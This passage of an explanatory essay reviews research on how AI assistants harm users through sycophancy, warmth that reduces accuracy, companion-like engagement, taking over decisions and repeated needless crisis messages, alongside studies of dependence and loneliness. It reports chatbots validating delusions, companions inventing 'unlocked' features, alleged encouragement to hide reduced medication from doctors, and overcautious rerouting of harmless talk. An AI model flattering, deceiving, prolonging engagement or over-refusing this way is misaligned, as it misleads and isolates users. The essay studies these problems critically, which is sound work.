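In messages to the other person in the dispute, 75% of participants who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsing ones. Endorsing replies also mentioned the other person less often, which may partly explain the difference. Participants trusted replies more when they were labelled as written by a person, but the label did not detectably change how much endorsement swayed them. The effect of endorsement held across ages, personalities and attitudes to AI, so Cheng and colleagues conclude that almost anyone can be susceptible.

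The main weakness is that the experiments had no neutral condition. The researchers tried neutral replies but found that people often read them as agreement. The table therefore compares endorsement with disapproval, and some of the difference may come from criticism making people doubt themselves. The effects were also smallest in the live chat, the most realistic of the three experiments. Because participants answered straight after one conversation, the study can't show whether the effect fades overnight or whether a tenth conversation adds as much as the first, and accumulation depends on both.

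### Warmth that costs accuracy

After a terrible week, a mother writes that she must have caused her son's tantrums by letting him have sugar. The assistant tells her that she is being far too hard on herself and that cutting out sugar is a loving step. Controlled trials have not found that sugar makes children hyperactive, so the accurate answer would also have relieved her guilt. One such exchange does her little harm. But a user who often writes when upset could pick up many false beliefs this way and, because the replies are kind, would have no reason to doubt them.

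In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested whether a warmer style makes models less accurate. They had GPT-4o rewrite the assistant's replies in 1,617 real conversations in a warmer style while keeping the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, training them a little further on the rewritten conversations. The original and warm versions both answered questions about trivia, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

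The warm models made more mistakes on all four. On plain questions, their error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average, a relative increase of about 60%. (The paper's abstract gives a higher range, 10 to 30 points.) The gap grew to 11.9 points when the user's message expressed sadness, and to 11 points when the user stated a wrong belief along with the question. If a user asked 200 factual questions a year, as hard as those in these tests, the warm model would give about 15 more wrong answers than the original, or about 24 more if every message expressed sadness.

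Any further training can damage a model, so the researchers also fine-tuned three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The cold models did about as well as the originals or better. The warm models kept most of their scores on standard tests of general knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests as often as before, so a provider relying on those tests could miss the problem. Instructing a model to be warm, without extra training, had a weaker and less consistent effect.

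The study, published in Nature in April 2026, involved no users, so it shows what warm models write but not how their readers are affected. Ibrahim and colleagues point out that commercial training is more sophisticated than theirs, and that messages combining distress with a factual question may be rare in practice. But they trained their models on ordinary conversations, and companion apps may use far more intimate ones.

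The two studies' findings about tone can both be true because they changed style in different ways. Cheng and colleagues changed the style of a reply while keeping its content fixed, and found that a warm style did not make endorsement more persuasive. Ibrahim and colleagues changed style through training, which also changed the content. A warm style may therefore have no added effect on a reader's judgment, even when it comes from a model that agrees too often.

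### Presenting itself as a companion

At midnight a user tells her assistant that she is going to bed. It replies that it has loved this evening, that it will be thinking about what she said about her father, and that it wonders what she would say to him now. She stays for another forty minutes. It is a good question, and on some nights it may help her. But if this happens every night, she loses sleep and time with other people. She also reads more replies, with shorter gaps between them, so the effects of the assistant's other habits have less time to fade.

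In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) count sycophancy among chatbots' "companionship-reinforcing behaviours". They argue that someone who feels close to a chatbot may find it harder to tell when to doubt its replies. A socially anxious person may also come to prefer a companion that never rejects them, and so meet fewer people who could correct a mistaken belief. They cite two studies from OpenAI and MIT that link heavy use to loneliness and dependence, mostly among the most isolated participants, but acknowledge that direct evidence is limited. In one study they cite, people's beliefs shifted more if they thought the chatbot was intelligent. Whether they thought it was conscious predicted the shift less well.

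To test the feedback between user and chatbot, Dohnány and colleagues had one copy of GPT-4o-mini play a user with some degree of paranoia and another copy play the chatbot. In 300 simulated conversations of ten turns, paranoia on each side increased paranoia on the other. This is weak evidence about people, since the users were simulated and the researchers had assigned the chatbot its personality, which was paranoid in some runs. It does show that a model can adapt to a suspicious user in a way that increases the suspicion.

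For *Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026), Eom, Renner and Chinn interviewed 20 long-term users of AI companions in November 2025. One described companions that claimed the user had "unlocked" secret features or achievements that did not exist. Two called their companions "yes men" and said they had to ask explicitly for criticism. Eom and colleagues argue that makers of companion apps have a commercial reason to deepen attachment, because subscribers pay for the relationship to continue. Makers of general-purpose assistants have less reason to, since companionship is only one use of their products.

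### How approval trains these behaviours

A provider can end up with an assistant that does all of this without anyone deciding that it should. The process starts with the people who rate replies. According to Dohnány and colleagues, raters share the usual human preference for comforting conclusions and for information that fits what they already believe. In the Science study, participants rated endorsing replies 9 to 15% higher in quality than disapproving ones and were about 13% more willing to return to the model, even though the endorsement had made them less inclined to apologise.

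The preference model has no access to the raters' reasons, so if raters choose agreeable replies slightly more often, the model scores such replies slightly higher, including on subjects the raters never saw. Training the assistant to score highly can then turn this slight preference into a strong habit of agreeing.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that raters choose an agreeable reply over a blunter one 55 times in 100. Preference models commonly treat the gap between two scores as the log-odds that raters will prefer one reply to the other, which here is $\ln(55/45)$, or about 0.20. In the standard form of RLHF, a penalty keeps the assistant close to its earlier behaviour while training pushes the scores up. When training has done all it can, the odds of the agreeable reply are

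$$\text{new odds} = \text{old odds} \times e^{\,\text{gap}/\beta}$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If $\beta$ is 0.1 and the assistant used to give the two replies equally often, it will now give the agreeable one about 88% of the time. The raters were almost evenly split, and the assistant is not.

Warmth can reduce accuracy by the same process if raters reward a gentle reply over a correct one. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest imitation as another possible route. In human conversation, people who are being kind often soften or avoid the truth, so a model that learns the style may learn the avoidance too. Their own models became less accurate even though the training used no ratings.

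The signal that encourages companionship is slightly different because it comes from usage. Before a release, OpenAI compares versions of ChatGPT on a small number of users, looking at their ratings, preferences and patterns of use. If a provider counts return visits or long conversations as success, a version that asks another question to keep a user talking at midnight will do well in the comparison. Dohnány and colleagues call the general problem proxy failure, in which a system improves on a measure, such as thumbs-up ratings, but drifts away from what the measure was meant to represent, such as a user's long-term wellbeing.

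### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's sycophantic update to GPT-4o went through nearly all of these steps in public. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that the company wanted to make the model's default personality "more intuitive and effective". The new training signal from users' ratings directly rewarded responses that users approved of, and users soon reported that the model praised almost any idea uncritically. OpenAI said the model also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

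OpenAI had several chances to notice the model's sycophancy before release. Its automated tests of behaviour showed good results, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused on malicious users, though OpenAI also checked how the model answered questions about subjects such as suicide. Staff were researching emotional reliance, but that work was not yet part of the release process. Nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, and some of the expert testers were more concerned about the change in the model's tone and style.

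OpenAI later said it had been wrong to rely on trial users' approval when some experts felt that something was off. The trial measured whether users liked the replies, which made it a poor test for an update whose fault was that it pleased users too much. The choice was still understandable, because a company that held back every update that seemed odd to someone would release very little.

The release began on Thursday, 24 April, and finished on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions a model receives before every conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Free users got the old model back before paying users, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025). The same report quotes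 Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive, who thinks new instructions can't simply remove a habit that training has built into a model's parameters.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when users like the model. The episode counts somewhat against the claim by Cheng and colleagues that developers have little incentive to curb sycophancy, since OpenAI acted within days. But that version was flattering enough to make the news, and a much milder shift might have passed the same tests and stayed in service for months. The update was also too short-lived to show the effects of long exposure.

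### Taking over decisions and wording

A tenant asks an assistant how to tell his landlord that the boiler has broken. The assistant writes the whole message, picks a date for the repair and offers to answer whatever the landlord sends back. He is busy, and the boiler gets fixed. After a year of similar help, he pastes in a colleague's party invitation and asks whether he should go. Nothing went wrong, but he has had less practice at wording awkward requests and working out what he wants, and he may trust himself less to do either.

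Most of the evidence on this behaviour is about how many people might be exposed to it, and the findings cited here do not show that anyone has lost an ability. Cheng and colleagues cite surveys in which nearly a third of US teenagers said they have serious conversations with an AI instead of people, and nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked one for relationship advice. *When AI Agrees Too Easily, It May Be Changing How We Think*, in MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East, reports that Cheng was led to study sycophancy partly by seeing students use AI for decisions about other people.

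Users may also have more reason to want this behaviour than any of the others. Someone who has dyslexia or is writing in a second language might give up on a letter if the assistant didn't write it for them. The tenant loses nothing by having his boiler letter written for him if he never needed to write well. The party example is more worrying, because people need to be able to tell what they would enjoy.

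### Repeated caution

A widow tells an assistant that evenings are hard and that she sometimes sees no point in cooking for one. She is hoping for a recipe and a bit of conversation. The assistant says it is sorry she is going through this, gives her a crisis line number and suggests a professional. The next evening she says something similar and gets the same message. By the end of the month she has stopped mentioning her husband. If she has nobody else to tell, the assistant's caution has made her more alone, and she may move to an app with fewer safeguards.

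Providers can respond cautiously with a refusal, a stock message or rerouting, which hands a sensitive conversation to a different model. One participant interviewed by Eom and colleagues said ChatGPT's tone changed abruptly after a reroute, with a blue badge at the bottom of the reply. "I felt stigmatized just for having a feeling," the participant said, comparing the experience to a punishment. This person had filed a disability-rights complaint against OpenAI and had received no answer more than a month later. Another participant said that filters had interrupted a harmless conversation about female sexual health. A third preferred the fixed disclaimers in Google's Gemini, which give a legal or medical warning without changing the conversation's tone.

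These accounts come from a few of the 20 participants, whom Eom and colleagues recruited from Reddit communities devoted to AI companions. The researchers treated the accounts as authoritative descriptions of people's experience and did not try to verify them. The interviews therefore show that some committed users feel hurt by safety measures, but not how many do or whether the hurt lasts. They also cannot include anyone whose life an intervention saved and who thought no more about it.

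The argument for intervening starts from cases in which reassurance may have killed someone. Business Standard (2026) describes a lawsuit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old software engineer with severe epilepsy who died in February 2026. They allege that ChatGPT encouraged her to cut down her medication and hide this from her doctors, and kept reassuring her as she described worrying symptoms. OpenAI called the case heartbreaking and said it involved an older version of ChatGPT. The parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine allege that ChatGPT endorsed his suicidal thoughts and failed to respond properly as the conversation moved towards self-harm. OpenAI denies responsibility. The report cites no court finding that supports either family's account, but if the allegations are true, Wan needed ChatGPT to keep telling her to see a doctor, even if the repetition was tiresome.

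Both sides can be right about what they have seen, because dangerous conversations are rare. Suppose that one conversation in a thousand involves real danger, and that a detector catches 90% of those but also goes off in 1% of the harmless ones. It will interrupt about eleven people who are in no danger for every one who is. Someone who talks about grief every evening will probably be among the eleven repeatedly. A provider might still accept this error rate, since an unwanted message only irritates a user and a missed crisis can end in a death. That reasoning is strongest for the first message. By the twentieth, the widow has learned nothing new from the message for weeks, and she has learned to keep quiet, which makes a real crisis harder to detect.

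Crisis messages also do little about the slower harms. Dohnány and colleagues point out that filters catch openly dangerous content, such as talk of suicide, but are fairly insensitive to early signs, such as a belief that strengthens slightly with each exchange. An assistant that interrupts the widow every night might never interrupt the man who is drifting away from his brother.

### What newer models do less often

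Most of the models in the Science and Nature studies are now old, and OpenAI has retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT. The best evidence of improvement concerns validation, especially of delusions. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, which summarises a Wall Street Journal report from October 2026, OpenAI says that GPT-5 reduced sycophancy by more than two-thirds compared with its predecessor. Outside researchers at the City University of New York and King's College London found GPT-5.2 much safer than GPT-4o, and the non-profit laboratory Transluce found that GPT-5.6 Sol was less likely to reinforce possible delusions or encourage unhealthy dependence.

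OpenAI also reports that its newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of replies during long simulated conversations about self-harm, up from 86% for an earlier model. At those rates, the earlier model would lapse about seven times in a fifty-reply conversation, and the newer models about once in every two such conversations. OpenAI ran these tests itself with simulated users, so results in real conversations may differ.

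Newer models are not necessarily safer. *“AI Psychosis” in Context* (2026) describes a test of five models on the same long, escalating history of delusional conversation. GPT-4o landed in the high-risk group, as did two newer models, Grok 4.1 Fast and Gemini 3 Pro. In *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, a news report for the Russian magazine TechInsider, Губайловский writes that Stanford researchers checked whether known weaknesses of language models had faded over the years. They found that nearly half had disappeared, on average 16 months after a paper first described them, but that the tendency to agree with users had grown stronger.

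These findings may conflict less than they seem to, because a model can stop endorsing delusions and still favour the user's view in ordinary conversation. In an informal test described in TechRadar's *‘ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless’*, a journalist claimed that social media had made people happier, and ChatGPT agreed with only part of the claim. When she made the opposite claim in a new conversation, it answered "Broadly, yes" and then added qualifications. Neither answer was flattery, but ChatGPT's initial position shifted with the user's. Short tests like this one also leave out the effects of memory, and Bensal and colleagues note that many sycophancy benchmarks also use brief question-and-answer chats.

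There is less evidence about the other behaviours. The studies of newer models don't measure how often an assistant takes over a decision or sends a needless crisis message. Stricter safety training could well have made the crisis messages more frequent. Some users also experienced the correction as a loss. One user interviewed by Eom and colleagues recognised that she was emotionally dependent on ChatGPT. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o, she found the new model "horrible", with no compassion or warmth.

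## When reliance becomes harmful dependence

The user who found GPT-5 "horrible" had lost a model she depended on. A blind person might be just as upset if the app that reads their letters aloud stopped working, but hardly anyone would conclude that the app had been bad for them. So if someone would find an assistant hard to give up, that doesn't show it is harming them. To show harm, we would have to compare how they are doing with how they would be doing if they used it less, and what to compare depends on the kind of reliance.

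### Signs of harm in different kinds of reliance

A user can rely entirely on an assistant for practical tasks, such as filling in forms or planning meals, without being harmed. This reliance becomes harmful if the user gets worse results than they would another way, or if an outage leaves them without something essential.

Overreliance, in research on decision aids, means trusting a system more than its accuracy warrants. How much trust is warranted depends on the stakes as well as the error rate. Suppose an assistant makes a mistake with probability $e$, an uncaught mistake costs the user $L$, and a check costs $c$ and always catches the mistake. Checking is worthwhile when

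$$eL > c$$

If the assistant misreads one label in a hundred and opening the wrong tin of soup is a $1 nuisance, not checking a soup label costs one cent on average. If a mistake with heart medication would cost $10,000, not checking that label costs $100 on average, and a user who still doesn't check is overrelying on the assistant. Nguyen and colleagues cite research showing that people rely on a system more when checking it takes more effort, which can be sensible by this calculation. Users are harmed when they act on wrong answers that a worthwhile check would have caught.

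The "emotional overreliance" that Nguyen and colleagues study in companion apps is closer to emotional dependence. A person who is emotionally dependent needs the assistant in order to calm down, feel valued or settle personal decisions. This has little to do with the assistant's accuracy, since someone can rely on a companion for comfort while doubting most of what it tells them. The dependence has become harmful if, for example, the person no longer trusts their own judgment, quarrels with a partner over the companion, or has less contact with other people than they need.

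A person loses skill when they become less able to do a task unaided. Researchers could detect this by comparing the person's unaided work with their work from before they had an assistant, or with the work of similar people who don't use one. The loss is harmful only if the person needs the skill or would want it back.

*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) uses Griffiths's model of behavioural addiction, which has six signs. The activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), they use it to change their mood, they need increasing amounts of it (tolerance), they feel bad without it (withdrawal), it damages the rest of their life (conflict), and they return to it after trying to stop (relapse). Someone absorbed in a good novel also shows salience and mood change. Conflict and relapse together are much better evidence of harm, because the person is losing sleep or friends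 over the activity and has tried to cut down but can't.

### A reading aid, a first draft and a confidant

A blind woman might use an assistant to read her letters, medicine labels and restaurant menus. She would find it very hard to give up, so she is dependent on it, but it has made her less dependent on the neighbour who used to read to her. Her main risk is overreliance, because she can't check a label without finding someone who can see it. If she once read braille and has let it lapse, an outage could also leave her worse off than before she had the assistant. Neither problem is a reason for her to use the assistant less in general, because she could ask a pharmacist to confirm the doses and keep braille labels on the medicine. She may also have lost some company, if the neighbour visited in order to read her letters.

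A student who used to write her own essays now gets a first draft of everything from an assistant and edits it. Her marks are fine, but students write essays partly to learn how to work out what they think, and she may be skipping that part. She may still be able to draft alone and just dislike starting from a blank page. She could test this by writing for an hour without the assistant. If the result is as good as her essays from two years ago, her reliance is a habit, but if it is much worse, she has lost some skill, though a few weeks of practice might restore it. A younger student who has always used an assistant has no earlier essays for comparison, so any harm would show only when her work is compared with that of classmates who learned to draft by themselves.

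A retired man who talks to an assistant every evening and confides in nobody else may have had nobody to confide in before, so his reliance doesn't show that the assistant has displaced anyone. Many people turn to assistants because other help is out of reach. *Evaluating safeguarding in multi-turn conversations with AI assistants* (Peart, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) cites a UK survey in which 37% of adults said they had used a chatbot to support their mental health or wellbeing. Of these users, 24% gave long waits for support as a reason, and 24% said they were uncomfortable discussing mental health with friends or family. Two-thirds found the chatbots beneficial and 20% said one had helped them avoid a possible crisis, while 11% reported receiving harmful information about suicide.

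We would have more reason to worry about the man if he had stopped answering his sister's calls since he began using the assistant, though he might have stopped without it. Because nobody else hears his side of things, nobody is likely to correct the assistant if it agrees with him too readily. Experiments are needed to find out whether people like him would have more company without an assistant.

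### The four-week trial with 981 people

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu et al., 2025) reports a four-week randomised trial by researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. Its 981 participants exchanged more than 300,000 messages with ChatGPT, or roughly eleven a day each. The researchers assigned each person to one of three modes (text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice) and one of three kinds of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended), which made nine groups of about 109 people.

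The trial measured loneliness, how much participants socialised with real people, emotional dependence on the chatbot, and problematic use, which is the outcome closest to behavioural addiction. It had no group that went without a chatbot, and it did not test whether participants lost skills.

The first version of the paper, from March 2025, suggested that voice helped. According to AI Frontiers' *A Glimpse into the Future of AI Companions*, light and moderate voice users were less lonely and less dependent than text users, but the advantage shrank with heavy use. The revised version, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), reports no significant effects from the assigned conditions, even though the conversations differed. Writers who still claim that voice reduces loneliness are relying on a result that the researchers have dropped.

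The revised paper reports that people who chose to use the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whichever group they were in. People who trusted the chatbot more, or found it more attractive as company, also tended to show more emotional dependence and problematic use. Although the trial was randomised, these links may not be effects of the chatbot. The researchers randomised the voice and the topic, but participants decided how long to talk, so the trial is no better than a survey at showing whether heavy use makes people lonelier.

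### Does use cause loneliness, or loneliness cause use?

Heavy chatbot use could accompany rising loneliness even if the chatbot had no effect on anyone. For example, a participant's girlfriend might leave him in the second week of the trial. Lonelier and with more empty evenings, he might start talking to ChatGPT for an hour a night. By the end of the month he would be a heavy user whose loneliness had risen, just as if the chatbot had caused it. This is reverse causation, in which the supposed effect is really the cause. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start would not remove it, because he wasn't lonely then. Fang raised much the same question with AI Frontiers, asking whether loneliness increases use or use increases loneliness.

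Following people for longer helps somewhat, because a cause has to come before its effect. *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?* (Psychological Science, 2026) surveyed more than 2,000 adults in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia four times over a year. When people used social chatbots more, they later tended to report more emotional isolation on a single-question measure. On a broader and more stable measure of social connection, people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more, but using chatbots more did not significantly predict a later loss of connection.

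Elizabeth Dunn, one of the researchers, said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* that it is intuitive for lonelier people to turn to AI, but more surprising that doing so may make them lonelier. Loneliness and chatbot use could reinforce each other. They could also share a cause, such as a move to a new city in March that leads someone to download a companion app in April and leaves them friendless by July. The paper calls its analyses exploratory and urges caution. That caution seems right, since the evidence that chatbots worsen loneliness comes from the single question and disappears with the broader measure.

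Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* (2026) reports lower wellbeing among people with small social networks who seek emotional support from AI companions. *People With AI Friends Feel Worse*, which seems to cover the same research, gives a correlation of −0.47 between companionship use and wellbeing among people who named companionship as their main reason for using a chatbot. This correlation is fairly strong, but people who use a chatbot mainly for companionship probably already lack it. Here too, the researchers did not establish whether the lower wellbeing or the chatbot use came first.

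### Trials in which chatbots did and didn't help

When researchers randomly assign who uses a chatbot, reverse causation can't explain a difference between the groups. UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a two-week trial with 296 first-semester university students. Each day, participants either texted a randomly chosen fellow student, talked to a supportive AI "friend", or wrote one sentence in a journal. Only those who texted another student became less lonely. Students who used the chatbot did no better or worse than those who kept a journal.

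*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) also found no significant overall change in loneliness, social health or relationships among people who used a chatbot, compared with a control group. These trials don't support the idea that a few weeks with a companion chatbot makes most people lonelier, though the averages could hide benefits to some people and harm to others.

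Other studies found benefits. The Stanford Social Innovation Review describes research by De Freitas in which AI companions reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did. PsyPost reports on a study that found Replika can ease loneliness. The studies may disagree partly because they measured loneliness at different times. Someone can feel less lonely right after a conversation but two weeks later be just as lonely as before.

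Even if the comfort didn't last, it would still have value. An hour's relief every evening for a year is a considerable benefit to someone in pain. But the person would be worse off if that relief kept them from doing something with a longer effect, such as joining a choir. New students are surrounded by possible friends, so an evening with a chatbot may replace an evening with one of them. The retired man with no other confidant may have no such alternative, and he might still find a chatbot more pleasant than a journal, even if it works only about as well.

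### Three weeks with a sycophantic assistant

These trials mostly tested whether a supportive chatbot helps. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the support consists of agreeing with the user. Their longest experiment lasted three weeks and had 1,364 participants, recruited to match the US population in age, gender and ethnicity. They randomly assigned people to a sycophantic assistant, a neutral one that presented several points of view, a challenging one that questioned the user's views, or no assistant at all.

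People with an assistant had four conversations a week, each of at least seven turns. They chose from 16 topics, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. The researchers designed these topics so that uncritical support might do some damage. All three assistants ran on the same version of GPT-4o with different instructions. The researchers had to run the neutral assistant's replies through the model a second time to remove leftover affirmation. None of the assistants remembered earlier conversations.

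The table compares the sycophantic assistant with the neutral one. Cohen's $d$ is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread among individuals, and researchers usually call a value of 0.2 small.

| Outcome | Sycophantic compared with neutral | Size of $d$ | Significant? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preference for close friends and family over the assistant for advice | 0.37 points smaller on a 7-point scale | 0.19 | Yes |
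| Satisfaction with real-world social interactions | 5.51 against 5.70 out of 7 | 0.20 | Yes |
| Time spent with other people | Almost no difference | 0.03 | No |
| Feeling understood by other people | Slightly lower | 0.08 | No |
| Intellectual humility | Almost no difference | 0.01 | No |
| Rating oneself above the average person | Slightly higher | 0.06 | No |

By the end, participants were nearly as inclined to take a personal problem to the sycophantic assistant as to their friends and family. Ibrahim and colleagues think this is because they felt understood by the assistant. People with the neutral assistant felt better understood by the humans in their lives than by the assistant, by 0.56 points, but with the sycophantic assistant the gap was only 0.13 points. In a statistical analysis, the narrower gap accounted for about 41% of the drop in social satisfaction. The researchers suggest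 that effortless understanding from an assistant raises the standard by which people judge everyone else.

The effects are small. With a $d$ of 0.20, if we picked one person at random from each group, the one with the sycophantic assistant would be less satisfied about 56 times in 100, compared with 50 if the assistant made no difference. Satisfaction was also an exploratory measure, and of the experiment's four main outcomes, only the preference for advice changed significantly. But Fang and colleagues' trial could easily have missed effects this small, so its lack of a significant effect doesn't mean there was none. Each of its modes had about 327 people, and a simple comparison of two groups that size has roughly an 80% chance of detecting a $d$ of 0.22.

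The experiment provides only partial evidence about how such effects accumulate. The shift in preference appeared early and then persisted, whereas it would have kept growing if the effects had steadily added up. The model of fading in the trust example would predict a plateau, although three weeks may be too short to tell a plateau from slow growth. The only measure that rose throughout was how well people felt the assistant understood them, even though the assistant began every conversation with no record of the last. An assistant with memory might produce a larger rise.

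The experiment also didn't show that anyone had become dependent. Participants saw other people as much as before, and their emotional wellbeing didn't differ according to which assistant they had. The researchers paid them to complete the sessions, so we can't tell from their regular use whether they would have struggled to stop. The effects also weren't concentrated among people with weak social networks, which is some evidence that isolated people aren't especially susceptible. But the sample was representative, so it probably included few people as isolated as the man with one confidant.

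Two of the team's shorter experiments suggest how displacement might begin. In one, 592 people discussed a personal problem with an assistant and then thought about discussing it with someone close to them. Those who had used the sycophantic assistant expected to need more effort to make the other person understand ($d$ of 0.18), and felt more strongly that they had already talked the problem through enough ($d$ of 0.26). Some of them may have been right, and skipping one conversation with a sister does little harm, but someone who feels this way every evening may stop phoning her. In the other experiment, 500 people tried all three assistants without knowing which was which, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one.

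Cheng and colleagues compared endorsement only with disapproval, so the neutral assistant also helps to interpret their results. In a further study of 1,099 people, Ibrahim and colleagues found that after one conversation about a conflict, the sycophantic assistant did not make people blame the other person more than the neutral one did, or make them less able to see that person's perspective. The two studies measured different outcomes, so they don't conflict directly. But part of the apparent effect of flattery in the earlier study may have come from removing criticism.

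*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) varied how strongly an assistant sought a relationship with the user, whereas *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful* varied how much an assistant agreed. The researchers in the 2025 study used a steering vector, an adjustment to a model's internal activity that makes a chosen behaviour stronger or weaker, and followed participants through 20 daily sessions. They assigned the level of relationship-seeking at random, so lonely people could not choose the most affectionate version. Ibrahim and colleagues list this experiment among several of similar length whose results on emotional wellbeing agree with theirs.

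### Signs of dependence in transcripts and posts

Volunteers who talk to an assigned chatbot for a few weeks are unlikely to become addicted to it, so researchers also study people who are already attached to one. Nguyen and colleagues used conversations from an earlier survey of 303 Character.AI and Replika users, 167 of whom had agreed to donate their data. After removing screenshots and pure role-play, they had 114 transcripts from 110 adults. Their taxonomy lists 14 behaviours that suggest emotional overreliance and, separately, signs of harm to the user, a particular relationship or the user's social life.

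Signs of overreliance appeared in well over half of the conversations but in only 9.8% of users' messages, and observable harm was much rarer. No single behaviour reliably went with harm, so a reader could conclude almost nothing from one message saying "I need you tonight". The combination of factors mattered, such as when a distressed user deferred to the companion's judgment and had little other support.

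The transcripts are less useful for studying how dependence develops. For the 63 people whose data included usable timestamps, the conversations covered a median of 0.1 days, or about two and a half hours. The average was 92 days because a few people had very long histories. The researchers could also count a harm only if it appeared in the conversation, and a man whose marriage is suffering may never mention this to his companion. Since fewer than 60% of the surveyed users agreed to donate their conversations, the rates may not hold even for the original group.

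Agarwal and colleagues looked for addiction on a much larger scale. They collected 248,830 posts from seven Reddit communities about AI companions and extracted 8,207 interactions between people and companions. They sorted the companions into ten roles, including soulmate, romantic partner, coach and guardian, and matched user-described harms to Griffiths's six signs. For companions in the romantic partner role, the most notable signs were mood modification (38%) and strong attachment (15%). Coaches and guardians were linked more to disruption to daily life (25% and 19%, respectively).

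Surprisingly, AI coaches are linked to more disruption than AI lovers. Perhaps people take orders from a coach that they would question from a companion. But people may look for a coach because their life is already going badly, which would be reverse causation again. Members of a community for people with AI partners may also be reluctant to call the relationship a disruption. The posts aren't enough to tell which of these explanations is right.

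Posts like these can show that an experience occurs and how people describe it, but not how common it is. People who use a companion for ten minutes a day and think no more about it have little reason to post, and people who are ashamed of their use are unlikely to. The sample also favours popular posts, because r/CharacterAI is large and the researchers took only its posts with a popularity score above 25. About 62% of the posts came from r/replika, so the results partly reflect a single app. Agarwal and colleagues say that they inferred the signs of addiction from what people wrote and diagnosed nobody. Some of the signs are also easy to meet. For example, the researchers count turning to the companion to regulate emotions as mood modification, though people also phone their friends for that reason.

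### When a provider withdraws or changes an assistant

Feeling distressed without an AI companion is one of the six signs of addiction. But if a provider closes an app or retires a model, all its users lose it at once, including those who were never addicted and those it had helped. Nguyen and colleagues cite a study of the closure of Soulmate, a companion app. Users described the closure as the loss of a relationship, and some reported grief, anxiety and trouble sleeping.

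This distress shows that a provider can cause harm by ending a service, even one that did no harm while it ran. It doesn't show that Soulmate had been bad for its users, since people also grieve for good friends. If their services closed, the blind woman would lose her independence overnight, and the retired man would lose his only confidant and have no one to tell about it. How badly someone suffers depends partly on what else they can rely on, so the same closure may annoy one user and devastate another.

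A change to the assistant's behaviour can have a similar effect even if the service stays open. The companion has the same name but answers differently, and a user who doesn't know about the update may wonder what they did wrong. Some changes are still necessary. Keeping a very sycophantic model in service to spare its most attached users would prolong any harm it was doing to them and to everyone else. A provider could soften the change by giving plenty of notice, keeping both versions available for a period, and letting users carry over saved memories. None of the trials described here tested whether such measures help.

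A closure could also help test for reverse causation, because it ends people's use on a date they didn't choose. Suppose researchers had measured loneliness among an app's users before it closed and again six months later, and had done the same for users of a similar app that stayed open. If the users who lost their app ended up less lonely than the others, the app had probably been keeping them lonelier, and if they ended up more lonely, it had probably been helping. Their distress in the first week wouldn't show which was true, because people would be upset in either case.

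## Whether a satisfied user can be harmed

Suppose the service never closes and the user who asks about trust never wants to leave it. After a year with the same assistant, the user has given nearly every reply a thumbs-up, no longer goes to the Thursday dinners, and finds life calmer without the quarrels. Suppose also that the friends were trustworthy all along. The user isn't distressed and has no complaint, so whether the assistant has done harm depends on what harm is and on what makes a life go well.

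### Worse off than what?

Philosophers usually define harm by comparing what happened with what would otherwise have happened. In the standard formulation given by Carlson (2018), an action harms a person overall if and only if she would have been better off, on balance, had it not occurred. LSE's *The real problem with counterfactual accounts of harm* (2026), which announces a critical paper by Adam Wingårdh, calls such accounts dominant. These accounts don't require the victim to feel anything. If a solicitor steals an inheritance before the heir hears of it, the heir is worse off but may still be cheerful.

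It is harder to say what would have happened otherwise. Suppose, in an invented example, that we measure a user's wellbeing by evenings per month with friends. The user had four before the assistant and now has two. Without an assistant, the user would have brooded over a quarrel that was already developing and ended up with one. With a better assistant, which asked how the friends saw things, the user would have had three. With a more flattering rival app, the user would have had none.

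| Comparison | Evenings with friends | The user, with two evenings, is |
|---|---|---|
| The user's past self | 4 | worse off by 2 |
| A better assistant | 3 | worse off by 1 |
| No assistant | 1 | better off by 1 |
| The rival app | 0 | better off by 2 |

Immerman's *Harm, baselines, and the worse than nothing account* gives a reason to distrust comparisons with the past. If a treatment slows a patient's decline, the patient still ends up worse off than before, but the disease did the damage and the treatment helped. Similarly, the quarrel may explain the whole fall from four evenings to two. A defender of the historical comparison can add that the event must have caused the decline, and *What it means for an event to harm* defends an account of this type. Immerman objects that someone who skins your knee by pushing you out of the path of a car has done you no harm overall.

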